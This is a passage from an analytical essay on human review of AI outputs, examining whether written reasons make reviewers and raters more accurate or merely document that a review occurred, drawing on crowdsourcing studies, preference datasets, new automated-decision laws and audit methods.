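The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts. If choosing more research counts as rejection, d′ was about 1.0 in every group. The people who saw reasons did about equally well with less reading. But they depended more on the AI's summary, so they would be less able to notice a wrong verdict if the summary left out the one passage that showed it was wrong.

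Results from other experiments with machine-written reasons differ even in the direction of the effect. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning beside the AI's suggestions made people more likely to accept wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Accuracy was 72.5% for people who saw explanations and 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. People who saw explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones.

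Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies, with 731 participants in total, that may explain the difference. In those studies, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the task oneself. A reader can compare each step of an LSAT argument with the text of the question, but may have little to compare with reasoning about what a tutor should do next. On this view, a supplied objection is useful when it shows the reviewer where to look.

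Naming an alternative may not be enough to help reviewers catch a wrong output. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which it had low confidence. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model's suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance. People still adopted the wrong suggestion 61% of the time.

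Supplied objections could also make reviewers' judgements more alike. In a trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who rated a conference paper from the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but the risk matters because organisations pay for a second reviewer to get an independent opinion, and two people who read the same objections may miss the same error.

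It is also unclear whether reviewers learn from a machine's objections. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with an AI corrected false beliefs but did not make people better at spotting new falsehoods on their own. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reported more encouraging results for explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. Those explanations address the person's own likely mistake, which may be why people learned more from them.

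### Having people find the objections

People can sometimes find faults in an answer even when they couldn't have produced a better one themselves. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people answered exam questions less accurately than the AI did. But when they critiqued a small model's answers to one set of maths questions, they were right 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the model. Critiquing might therefore suit reviewers whose own answers would be too unreliable to check the output against. But this result compares people with the model, so it can't show whether writing a critique works better than just checking the answer.

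*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier research in which questions that prompt reasoning helped people recognise flawed claims in a model's answers. People can also question the model itself. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who checked a language model's answers with its help did worse overall than the model alone. But in 72 cases they reached the right answer even though the model's initial guess was wrong, sometimes by pressing it for relevant information.

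One way to discourage empty objections is to use each objection to revise the output. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a system in which people critique a model's description of a video and the model then rewrites the description from the critique. A critique such as "The model may have made a mistake" would be useless there because it doesn't identify anything to change.

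A machine could also play devil's advocate, arguing against whatever the reviewer is inclined to do. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) suggests having users "defend" their decisions against such arguments before the decisions become final. It predicts some resistance from people used to helpful assistants. Given Tetlock's results on commitment, the argument would probably help more while the reviewer is still undecided.

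### A refused benefits claim under three questions

Suppose an AI system drafts decisions on claims for housing support, and a caseworker must approve each one before the letter goes out. One draft refuses a claim because the applicant's bank statement for March shows £2,400 in wages, and the limit is £1,900 a month. She earns £1,200 every four weeks and was paid on both 1 and 29 March. Over a year she averages £1,300 a month, so she qualifies. Her payslips are in the file, but the draft doesn't mention them.

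If the screen has a box labelled "Any concerns?", the caseworker will probably write "no", because the sum in the draft is correct and the bank statement supports it. Raising a concern would also mean explaining it, so the box works much like a rule requiring reasons only for rejections. A caseworker who has noticed the payslips can mention them there, but the box doesn't help anyone notice them.

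Asking "What does this assume?" is more promising. The caseworker might write that the statement is complete, or that March was a normal month, which takes about a minute to check against the payslips. The question doesn't imply that the draft is wrong, so if the assumption holds, the caseworker can approve the draft without inventing a fault. But every decision rests on dozens of assumptions, and someone in a hurry will pick a safe one, such as that the applicant gave her real name. A list of suggested assumptions would help only if it included the one about March.

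The third version reads, "This decision was overturned; why?" An experienced caseworker knows why tribunals overturn refusals, so they would readily suspect a wrong income figure and check the payslips. A new caseworker has no past cases to draw on and may write only that "the information was incorrect".

The same question would work poorly if the draft had wrongly approved a claim, because people who receive too much money seldom appeal. The caseworker would need a different failure to explain, such as an audit that found an overpayment. Even when a refusal is sound, the caseworker must still think of a reason for the reversal, and some reasons are impossible to check, such as new evidence that the applicant brought to the hearing. Worries like that could lead caseworkers to send back sound drafts.

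Ghosh's raw results are a weak reason to try the assumptions question first, but Ghosh did not test anything like the third version. The agency could compare all three by planting wrong refusals and wrong awards among the drafts and counting how many correct drafts each group of caseworkers sends back. It could add a fourth group, whose screen lists the documents in the file that the draft did not use. In this case the list would contain two payslips, and opening them would take less time than answering any of the questions.

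## Written reasons from people who rate machine outputs

Companies that build search engines and chatbots pay people to judge what these systems produce. A rater might decide whether a web page answers a search query, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Developers use the ratings to measure a system or to train it. To train a chatbot, they often first train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly.

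Raters, like reviewers, judge outputs that may be wrong, and they can easily click without reading them. But a rating doesn't release or block the output, several people usually rate the same item, and the developer can throw out a bad rating before using it. Two chatbot answers may also be equally good, leaving no error to miss.

### Helping the rater or helping the checker

Raters who have to explain each rating in a sentence may read more closely to write it, and so rate more accurately. Or they may rate as carelessly as before, but the sentence lets a checker see when a rater has mixed up the two answers being compared.

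Written reasons can improve a dataset without making raters more careful, because a checker can use them to filter out bad ratings. Suppose 70 of 100 ratings are right, and a checker discards 25 whose written reasons are poor. If 20 of those 25 ratings were wrong, 65 of the remaining 75 are right, and accuracy rises from 70% to 87%. Someone who saw only the finished dataset might wrongly conclude that writing reasons had made the raters more careful.

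If a written reason helps only a later checker, it comes too late for a programmer approving a coding agent's commands, because the commands run immediately. When a caseworker's draft letter waits a day for a second signature, a written reason could improve the letter by helping either the person who writes the reason or the second signer.

### Copying out the passage that supports a rating

For *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. They used 700 pages already rated by assessors for TREC, a long-running American programme for testing search systems. In the standard version of the task, workers gave only a rating, while in the other they also pasted in two or three sentences from the page to support it. Each page got five ratings in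 each version.

| Share of pages rated correctly | Rating only | Rating and passage |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 65% | 80% |
| Five raters combined | 86% | 92% |
| Five raters combined, after dropping ratings with unusual passages | – | 96% |

The researchers ignored the passages when they calculated the first two rows, so those gains can't come from checking. If raters were equally accurate on relevant and irrelevant pages, the gain for one rater would mean that d′ rose from about 0.8 to about 1.7, a large improvement in discrimination. The researchers don't report the two kinds of error separately.

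The standard version left a lot of room for improvement. A worker who called every page relevant would have scored 54%, so some workers were probably barely reading. Having to paste a passage at least makes them look at the page, much as having to type the right figure made people look back at the table in Beck and colleagues' experiment. This may also be why supporting reasons helped here but not in Koriat's quiz, where volunteers had nothing to look up.

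McDonnell and colleagues also suggest that workers cheat less when they think someone could catch them. Software can easily check whether a pasted passage appears on the page. If the risk of being caught explains the improvement, the effect depends on raters believing that someone checks, and it might fade once they noticed that nobody did.

Pasting a passage added little time for experienced workers, who took 29 seconds with a passage and 27 without. These workers, the 8% who completed at least 20 tasks, supplied about half of all ratings. Newcomers took longer to get used to pasting passages, and people who found it slow may have left before their 20th task. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues, marking the phrases that supported a rating doubled the time the rating took.

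Some of the gain in accuracy could also come from workers avoiding or abandoning the task. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) point out in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, a longer report of the same experiment, that both versions paid five cents. Workers who expected pasting a passage to take longer may have avoided that version, abandoned it or rushed it. If the careless workers stayed away or quit, the remaining ratings would be more accurate even if pasting had no effect.

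Kutlu and colleagues therefore compared workers with similar experience. Among experienced workers, accuracy was 63% without a passage and 78.5% with one. Among the others, it was 61.5% without and 74.7% with. Experience doesn't explain the gain, but differences in care still might, since a careless worker can also complete 20 tasks. The comparison also covers only 43% of the data, because the rest was lost after the first paper. Experienced workers supplied about three-quarters of the surviving ratings, compared with half in the full study, so the surviving data are not representative. A smaller pilot that paid double for the passage version showed the same trends, which makes it less likely that equal pay produced the result.

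Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The standard version's agreement statistic, a kappa of 0.61, implies that two raters gave the same verdict on at least 80% of pages. If each was right on 65%, both must have been wrong on about a quarter. Yet five raters combined were wrong on only 14%, and combining ratings can't remove errors that most raters share. The version with passages did better on every measure, so the direction of the result is more believable than its exact size.

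Free-text reasons have a weaker record. Kutlu and colleagues report that in an image-labelling experiment, Chang and colleagues (not the forecasting researchers) found that asking for justifications without using them further did not raise accuracy. Drapeau and colleagues had workers justify their answers and then reconsider them after reading an opposing argument. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more workers improved it more. McDonnell's method of having raters paste passages was cheaper, since three raters who did so approached 90% accuracy, compared with 86% for five who didn't.

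All of this evidence predates chatbots that could do the task. A worker today could ask one to rate the page and find a supporting passage, and the passage would then show only that the page contains those sentences. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) tried to prevent this by disabling right-clicks and the copy shortcut, which would also get in the way of anyone honestly pasting a passage.

### Whether the passage helps a second person

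In a third version of the task, McDonnell and colleagues showed later workers a rating by "Tom", with the passage he had pasted, and asked whether they agreed. For a search about dogs to adopt, Tom had rated a page "definitely not relevant" but pasted in a passage about rescue dogs that needed a home. Finding the passage hadn't kept him from misrating the page, but the next worker saw the contradiction and corrected the rating.

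McDonnell and colleagues report that review fixed 82% of the first raters' errors and introduced no new ones. Those figures imply a final accuracy of 96%, the accuracy they report for one rater and four reviewers. One rater and one reviewer reached 85%, so an employer who can afford only one reviewer shouldn't expect 96%.

It is also unclear how much the passage contributed. No group of reviewers saw Tom's rating without the passage, and reviewers might have caught many of the same errors just by looking at the page again. They also had to write why they agreed or disagreed, which could have made them more careful.

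Software can also use the passages to filter ratings. The 96% in the last row of the table comes from dropping ratings whose passages had little in common with those other raters chose for the same page. But when the same group tried this on a larger collection of about 25,000 ratings in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), it lowered accuracy. Raters can reach the right answer from different passages, so an unusual passage doesn't necessarily mean the rater was careless.

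Passages also support some ratings better than others. A sentence about dog adoption can prove that a page is relevant, but no single sentence can prove that a whole page is irrelevant, and some workers typed "N/A" instead of quoting one. The researchers still required a passage for "not relevant", because requiring one only for the other ratings might have pushed workers towards "not relevant". Reviewers of automated outputs would have the same difficulty when they accept an output, because they can quote an error but can't quote a line that shows there are no errors.

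### NVIDIA's justifications for preferring an answer

The chip maker NVIDIA has collected written reasons on a much larger scale. For the dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters saw a prompt and two chatbot answers. They scored each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, said which was better and by how much, and wrote a justification. The justifications averaged about 100 words. Three to five people rated most pairs.

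Agreement between raters rose from a moderate kappa of 0.489 to 0.878 in the final data because NVIDIA filtered the ratings, not because raters gave written reasons. NVIDIA kept the three most similar ratings for each pair, then removed pairs whose remaining ratings still differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Removing disagreement in this way raises agreement whether or not the remaining ratings are right.

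NVIDIA discarded 7.6% of the justifications because the raters hadn't stated which answer was better, as the standard format required. Some raters had written that the answers were equally good, although the form had made them choose one. A checker could have used such mismatches to find ratings that didn't reflect the rater's opinion.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on the reasons. A model that learned to write a justification before choosing an answer got 88.1% on RewardBench, a test of how well models pick the better answer. A model that learned only to name the better answer got 90.0%, and NVIDIA's best model, which used the raters' scores, got 94.1%. The researchers caution that the dataset was small and that more structured reasons might work better.

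This comparison cannot show whether writing justifications made the ratings better or worse, because every rater had to write them. Even the model that saw no justifications learned from the ratings of people who had written them, so the result shows only that the text was not useful for training this kind of model.

The follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has the same gap. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions judged over 40,000 pairs of answers. They had to give a reason of 10 to 50 words and could search the internet, but not use a language model. Final agreement was 0.890, about the same as in the earlier dataset, even though the longest permitted reason was half the earlier average. Long reasons may therefore be unnecessary, but NVIDIA had also recruited more specialists and changed the prompts. The researchers attribute the high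 agreement to recruitment, quality control and filtering, and don't mention the written reasons.

### Reasons that fit the wrong rating

A checker can use a rater's written reason to catch a bad rating only if the reason reflects how the rater decided. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and the reasons they gave were based on differences that didn't exist.

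In the first NVIDIA dataset, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or raters may have favoured whichever answer they read last. The justifications are unlikely to show which explanation is right, because a rater swayed by the order would probably still write that the second answer was clearer. *Aligning to Illusions* tests a more extreme case, in which researchers secretly swap a rater's choice to see whether the rater notices. A rater who doesn't notice could give a checker a sensible defence of the answer they had rejected.

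Written reasons can help a checker spot people who did no work. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, three workers labelled each example and briefly explained their labels. The researchers read every submission and rejected 49.2% of them, often because the explanation was missing or meaningless. They don't compare this with screening on the labels alone, and some rejected workers may have labelled honestly but written a lazy explanation.

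Other recent studies observed what careful raters do, but did not assign anyone to do it. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), workers judged whether statements were true, and the worst judgements tended to come with justifications that the workers had not copied from the web page they cited. The differences were small, and may arise because diligent people are more likely to open the page. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters chose a reason for each preference from a short list, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the answers. The link between agreement and the chosen reason fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

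In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a more recent preference dataset, raters could choose whether to write reasons. Comparing those who did with those who didn't would show little about the effect of writing them, because people may write only when they have a strong view. Ten of the raters repeated some comparisons three days later and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time, so there is clearly room to make ratings more reliable.

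### How to tell the two effects apart

An experiment would have to randomly assign raters to write reasons or not, after they had accepted the job and for the same hourly pay. It would also have to report how many in each group quit. Some of the pairs should have a known right answer. RM-Bench, another test that NVIDIA used, has pairs in which one answer contains a planted error, sometimes only a word long. A third group could wait for as long as writing takes, as some of Liu's judges did.

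The researchers should score every rating before removing any, because filtering can change the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that when they dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If researchers filtered first and then compared raters who wrote reasons with raters who didn't, they couldn't tell whether the writers had rated better or the filter had worked better on them.

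To measure how much the reasons help a checker, the researchers could give the writers' ratings to a second group and hide the reasons from half of it. Both halves would see the same ratings, so any difference between them would come from reading the reasons. The researchers should count the correct ratings that checkers overturn as well as the errors they fix, since a well-written reason for a wrong rating could persuade a checker to accept it.

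Pairs with planted errors are a better test of how carefully raters work than repeated ratings. Where there is no right answer, researchers could ask raters again a few days later, as the memory study did, but people who wrote a reason may remember it and repeat their choice. That would make them more consistent without making them more careful.

None of this would be expensive for a company that already collects ratings. If NVIDIA had hidden the reason box from a random 5% of its raters, about 320 people would have rated outputs without writing reasons, and the rest of the dataset would have been unaffected.

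## Written reasons as evidence that a review took place

Suppose a caseworker wrongly approves a refusal of housing support and records this note in the agency's log: "Income for March was £2,400, above the limit of £1,900. I have considered the evidence and agree." A year later the applicant complains, and an auditor reads the note. It is clear, signed and correct about the bank statement, but the caseworker could have written it without opening the payslips.

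Organisations claim that written reasons improve a review and that they prove it took place. The experiments support the first claim in some conditions, mainly when people write before deciding or have to go back to the evidence. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a caseworker who checks the payslips, corrects the draft and types "done" has reviewed it properly but left almost no proof.

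Proof of review appeals to regulators because they arrive months after the decision, when nobody can observe the reviewer at work. A stored reason is easy to demand, and an inspector can read it without understanding the software. It also gives the person affected something specific to dispute.

Many legal protections also depend on whether a human took part in a decision. *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an essay published by SmarterArticles, reports that the researcher Ben Wagner coined "quasi-automation" in 2019 for systems that include people only as rubber stamps. He warned that rules written for fully automated decisions stop applying once someone rubber-stamps the result. A company therefore gains from showing that a person was involved, and a regulator has to ask for more than the reviewer's name.

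The essay's main example is an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, where a system tracked productivity and generated warnings and dismissals. About 300 full-time workers from a workforce of about 2,500 lost their jobs for inefficiency in roughly a year. Amazon responded that supervisors could override the system. That may well be true, but readers can't tell from it how many of the 300 cases a supervisor examined.

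### What four laws ask for

Four recent laws and sets of rules deal with human review, and they mostly ask for something other than written reasons.

| Law | What it asks of the review | What goes in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's automated-decision rules | Other information considered, with enough time, authority and expertise | Under the August 2026 draft, reasons for the result of a review that someone requests |
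| California's SB 947 | Information that corroborates the machine's output | A notice that a human corroborated it |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Human intervention for people who ask for it, and a way to contest the decision | Information for the person about the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People able to understand, override and stop the system | Nothing about individual decisions |

Colorado adopted its rules in November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text on hiring. If an employer looks at an automated score before or while deciding, the rules presume that the score materially influenced the decision, which brings the tool under the law. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed "substantial information" other than the score, and had the time, authority and expertise to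 do so. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it. (The rules are due to take effect in January 2027, but a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.)

This part of the rules is about conditions and conduct, and an employer could meet it with interview notes or calendar entries. An earlier version came closer to testing independence. The law firm Ogletree reports that the attorney general's office considered two standards, one of which would have let employers rebut the presumption by showing that the decision maker had recorded a judgement before seeing the output. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the other standard would be easier for employers to satisfy.

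The August 2026 draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) required written reasons when a rejected applicant asked for a human review. The employer had to keep a written justification for approving, modifying or overriding the output of the automated decision-making technology (ADMT). Unlike the Home Office's rule for its immigration tool, this requirement covered agreement with the output as well as disagreement. The reasons sent to the applicant had to be specific to the evidence, "not a recitation of the ADMT's general logic". The record also had to include timestamps and the reviewer's identity, authority and training. Colorado revised the draft before adopting it, so an employer should check the final text before designing a form based on these requirements.

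The draft would have blocked some empty reviews. It barred senior managers from steering the reviewer, which would help the caseworker whose manager chose the risk-scoring tool. But it required a record of the evidence "available to the reviewer", not the evidence the reviewer used. The housing caseworker's file would pass because it contained the payslips, whether or not the caseworker used them.

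Another weakness of Colorado's approach is that an employer can produce evidence of review by overturning scores at random. The draft treated a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review, and Staney reports that the adopted text counts a decision that departs from the machine's output as evidence for the employer. Suppose ten of every 100 scores are wrong and an employer tells its recruiters to go against five at random. On average, they will fix 0.5 errors and overturn 4.5 correct scores. The number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 86, but the employer has five documented disagreements to show the state.

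SB 947, which California's governor signed in September 2026, applies from July 2027 to employers that rely primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. A person must first corroborate the system's output, for example with performance evaluations, work samples or witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. SmarterArticles reports that the worker afterwards gets a written notice that a human corroborated the output, and can ask for a description of the data. The notice doesn't have to include the reviewer's reasons for agreeing with the output.

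Corroboration calls for evidence rather than just a reason, and how strict it is depends on where the evidence comes from. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill describes a duty to conduct "an independent investigation". CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers, describes a looser duty in the bill as passed, under which the reviewer may use the data that produced the output or other relevant information. If a system flags a warehouse worker for 40 idle minutes, a reviewer who opens the same scanner log will find the same 40 minutes, but one who calls the supervisor might learn that the conveyor belt had broken down.

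The word "corroborate" also leads reviewers to look for support, which did not help Koriat's volunteers. But dropping the case takes no extra work, so the law, like the antibiotic prompts, should make people somewhat more willing to hold back.

Article 22C of the UK GDPR, Britain's data protection law, covers significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. People affected must be able to get information about the decision, give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article doesn't require reviewers to record their reasons, but a record could still matter a great deal, because the article doesn't apply if the organisation can show meaningful involvement. Under the ICO's guidance on AI, reviewers should take an active part, weigh the recommendation against other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Their decisions may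 count as solely automated if they routinely agree with the recommendations and can't demonstrate a genuine assessment. The obvious way for an organisation to respond to that concern is to produce a log of the reviewers' reasons.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly governs how companies build high-risk systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system, and they should stay aware of automation bias. The article doesn't require them to write anything down. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, it generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, so written reasons can't replace the second check.

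### What clinicians type when they override an alert

For over 20 years, hospitals have been collecting doctors' written reasons for disagreeing with a computer. When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact, the software shows a warning, and the doctor often has to give a reason before going ahead. This is fairly close to reviewing an automated output, except that the doctor is also defending their own order.

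*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle et al., 2007) examined 291,890 overrides at six medical centres for American military veterans. The software required a reason for the most serious warnings, but it could only make prescribers enter something, and 53% of the responses to these warnings fell into the category "no reason provided". Other common answers were that the patient was already taking the combination or that someone was monitoring the patient. The researchers judged only 20% of the responses useful to the pharmacist who had to check the order.

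Those stock answers are the hardest to interpret. "Patient being monitored" may be true and a very good reason to go ahead, but a doctor who had just looked up the blood tests would type the same words as one who only wanted to dismiss the warning. An auditor can count the blanks but can't tell from a stock phrase whether the doctor was careful. A blank doesn't mean that the prescription was wrong either, since many of these warnings are about combinations that doctors use safely every day.

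Such comments can reveal problems with the software. For *Cranky Comments* (2019), Aaron and colleagues read the comments clinicians typed when overriding 120 alert rules, each of which had drawn at least ten comments. They concluded that 62 of the rules were broken and another 13 could be improved. An annoyed doctor who types that the patient had the organ removed years ago gives the hospital specific information about its software. So an organisation may have a good reason to keep the comment box even if it learns little about whether reviewers are paying attention.

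An acceptable written reason is evidence of a review only to the extent that reviewers who looked at the file produce one more often than reviewers who didn't. Suppose reviewers look at the file in half of an agency's reviews. They write an acceptable reason 95% of the time when they have looked and 30% of the time when they haven't. An auditor who reads an acceptable reason should then put the chance that the reviewer looked at the file at 0.475/(0.475 + 0.15), or 76%. An unacceptable reason is stronger evidence in the other direction, because it lowers the chance from 50% to about 7%.

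If every reviewer then gets a button that drafts the reason, the careless reviewers also submit an acceptable reason 95% of the time. An auditor who reads one is still only 50% sure that a review took place, the same as before reading it. These figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them. A written reason stops being evidence of a review once reviewers who didn't look can produce one as good as those who did.

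### How the machine's reasons become the reviewer's

The simplest way to give written reasons without reviewing a case is to copy them, as the insurer's reviewer could do with the reasons listed beside a fraud flag. A reviewer can also ask a chatbot to write the text. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites an estimate that 33–46% of crowdworkers used language models for a writing task. An honest reviewer can also repeat the machine's explanation because they find it convincing.

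*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested how persuasive such explanations are in a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners decided which of 48 entries to a 2024 health equity challenge should advance to the next round. Each person worked under two of three conditions, assigned at random: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

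Screeners who had AI help, with or without a rationale, were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Adding a rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry, or failing it on objective criteria, which screeners could check against facts. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on criteria that were a matter of personal judgement, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Experts were no less susceptible than other screeners.

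There is no correct verdict on whether a health project is promising enough, so the screeners' extra agreement with GPT-4 wasn't necessarily a mistake, and GPT-4 may have made good points. But its rationale influenced screeners where they had the least to check it against, and a regulator who relied on written reasons would have the same problem on those questions. A screener persuaded by the rationale could also have restated its fluent paragraph if asked for a justification.

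Mouse tracking gave a slightly more hopeful result. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override that recommendation, especially if they had a rationale to read. Lane and colleagues suggest that these screeners may have been sceptical or looking for grounds to disagree. Nobody assigned screeners to click more, so the result doesn't show that clicking made them sceptical.

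A reviewer is most useful when they have information the AI lacks, but reading the AI's reasoning can draw their attention away from that information. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people play hiring managers. In the second half of the task, participants could see each candidate's rating for personality fit, which was the best single predictor of the right answer and which they knew the AI didn't have. They made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again, earning a small payment for every correct choice.

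People who saw only the recommendation agreed with it in 77.3% of these cases. Agreement was 81.3% among those who also saw a short version of the AI's reasoning and 81.7% among those who saw a long one. The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 points without the reasoning, 16.2 with the short version and 15.0 with the long one. Some of that difference may arise because people who saw the reasoning were already more accurate. It had helped them a little in the first half, when they knew no more than the AI did. Still, neither a warning about the missing information nor a first judgement of their own fully protected people from persuasive reasoning that left it out. If reviewers based their written reasons on the AI's reasoning, they would probably leave it out too.

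Welzel and Vincent studied how AI suggestions influence what people write, particularly when they don't copy word for word. Forty-seven people read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks about it, at least one of them with an AI suggestion on the screen. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and an outline for the creative task. The researchers compared every response with the suggestion, including responses from people who hadn't seen it. Those responses served as a baseline, because any two people writing about the same story will use some of the same words.

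People who saw the complete answer wrote text that was closer to it in wording and sentiment. The similarity scores pick up both borrowed phrases and subtler influence, so they don't show how much of the effect would remain without the copied phrases. The complete answer was also always paired with the analytical task, so it's hard to say whether an outline is safer. The result means that an auditor who uses software to search for pasted sentences will miss some reasons that began with the machine. It would be better to compare reviewers who saw the machine's rationale with reviewers who didn't, as this experiment did.

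Colorado's draft said that automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in a requested human review, which might have helped. Staney reports that the adopted rules keep this ban. But the statute excludes from its definition of the technology some tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. A company might argue that a chatbot that only words the reviewer's justification is such a tool. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, since the exclusion may be narrower than that.

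### Checks that good writing can't satisfy

Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a public comment on Colorado's rules, asks for records made during the review that show what a reviewer "actually considered". Even a sincere statement from the reviewer can't fully show that. Several other checks come closer, but they take more resources than a text box for written reasons.

An organisation can measure missed errors directly by planting outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer accepts, as Anthropic did with a dangerous command. To measure how well reviewers tell correct outputs from wrong ones, someone must also check a sample of the outputs they reject to see how many were correct.

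With few planted errors, the organisation can only roughly estimate how often a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches six of ten, their true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 90%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range is about 50% to 70%. Planting one error in every 50 outputs adds only 2% to the workload. At that rate, a programmer who sees 200 prompts a day would reach 100 planted errors in five weeks. A caseworker who handles ten drafts a day would need about two years, so an agency would have to pool results across a team.

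Preparation takes most of the effort, because somebody has to write errors that resemble real ones, and the system must stop them from taking effect when a reviewer accepts them. If the fakes are easy to recognise, reviewers will learn to spot them rather than real errors. Reviewers who know about the test may also become more careful, which is welcome but makes the results a poor guide to how they worked before. The score describes a reviewer or a team, so it can't establish that anyone read a particular applicant's file.

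In a **blind second review**, another person decides a random sample of the same cases without seeing what the first reviewer decided or wrote. The organisation should draw the sample after the first decision, so that nobody knows beforehand which cases will be reviewed again.

The second reviewer should work from the file alone, even though reviewers normally see the machine's output. If both reviewers saw the output and accepted everything unread, they would agree on every case and get a perfect score on the check. In the housing case, a second reviewer who had never seen the draft refusal would have to work out the applicant's income for themselves, and would probably open the payslips to do it.

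Having a second person review a sample of decisions from scratch measures how often their judgement differs from the one on record. It doesn't measure accuracy, because the second reviewer can also be wrong, and sensible people differ over borderline cases. For an agency with 1,000 decisions a month that take ten minutes each, re-reviewing 5% takes a little over eight hours a month, plus a third person's time to settle the disagreements. It only works for outputs that a person can judge from scratch, which rules out most of a coding agent's commands.

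**Comparing the stated reasons with the evidence opened.** Software can log which documents a reviewer opened and for how long, and compare this with the reasons they gave. A note that relies on a payslip nobody opened is a warning sign however well it reads. Timestamps alone provide a crude version, since nobody reads a 60-page file in nine seconds. (A review that lasted an hour may have included lunch.)

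The log can show differences that don't appear in the decisions. For example, Warren and colleagues found that people read less when they saw machine-written reasons.

The log is inexpensive if the documents already sit in a system that records access. Otherwise the employer has to build one, and staff may reasonably object to having every click recorded. The log can show that a reviewer opened a payslip, but not that they thought about it. It can also raise false alarms, for example when a reviewer cites a figure from a summary screen without opening the document itself. As with the forecasters graded on their methods, rewarding reviewers for opening more documents may not make them more accurate.

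Unlike the other checks, this one can run before the decision takes effect. If the housing caseworker signs a refusal on grounds of income while two payslips in the file are still unopened, the system could hold the letter until the caseworker opens them. This wouldn't require analyzing the caseworker's note.
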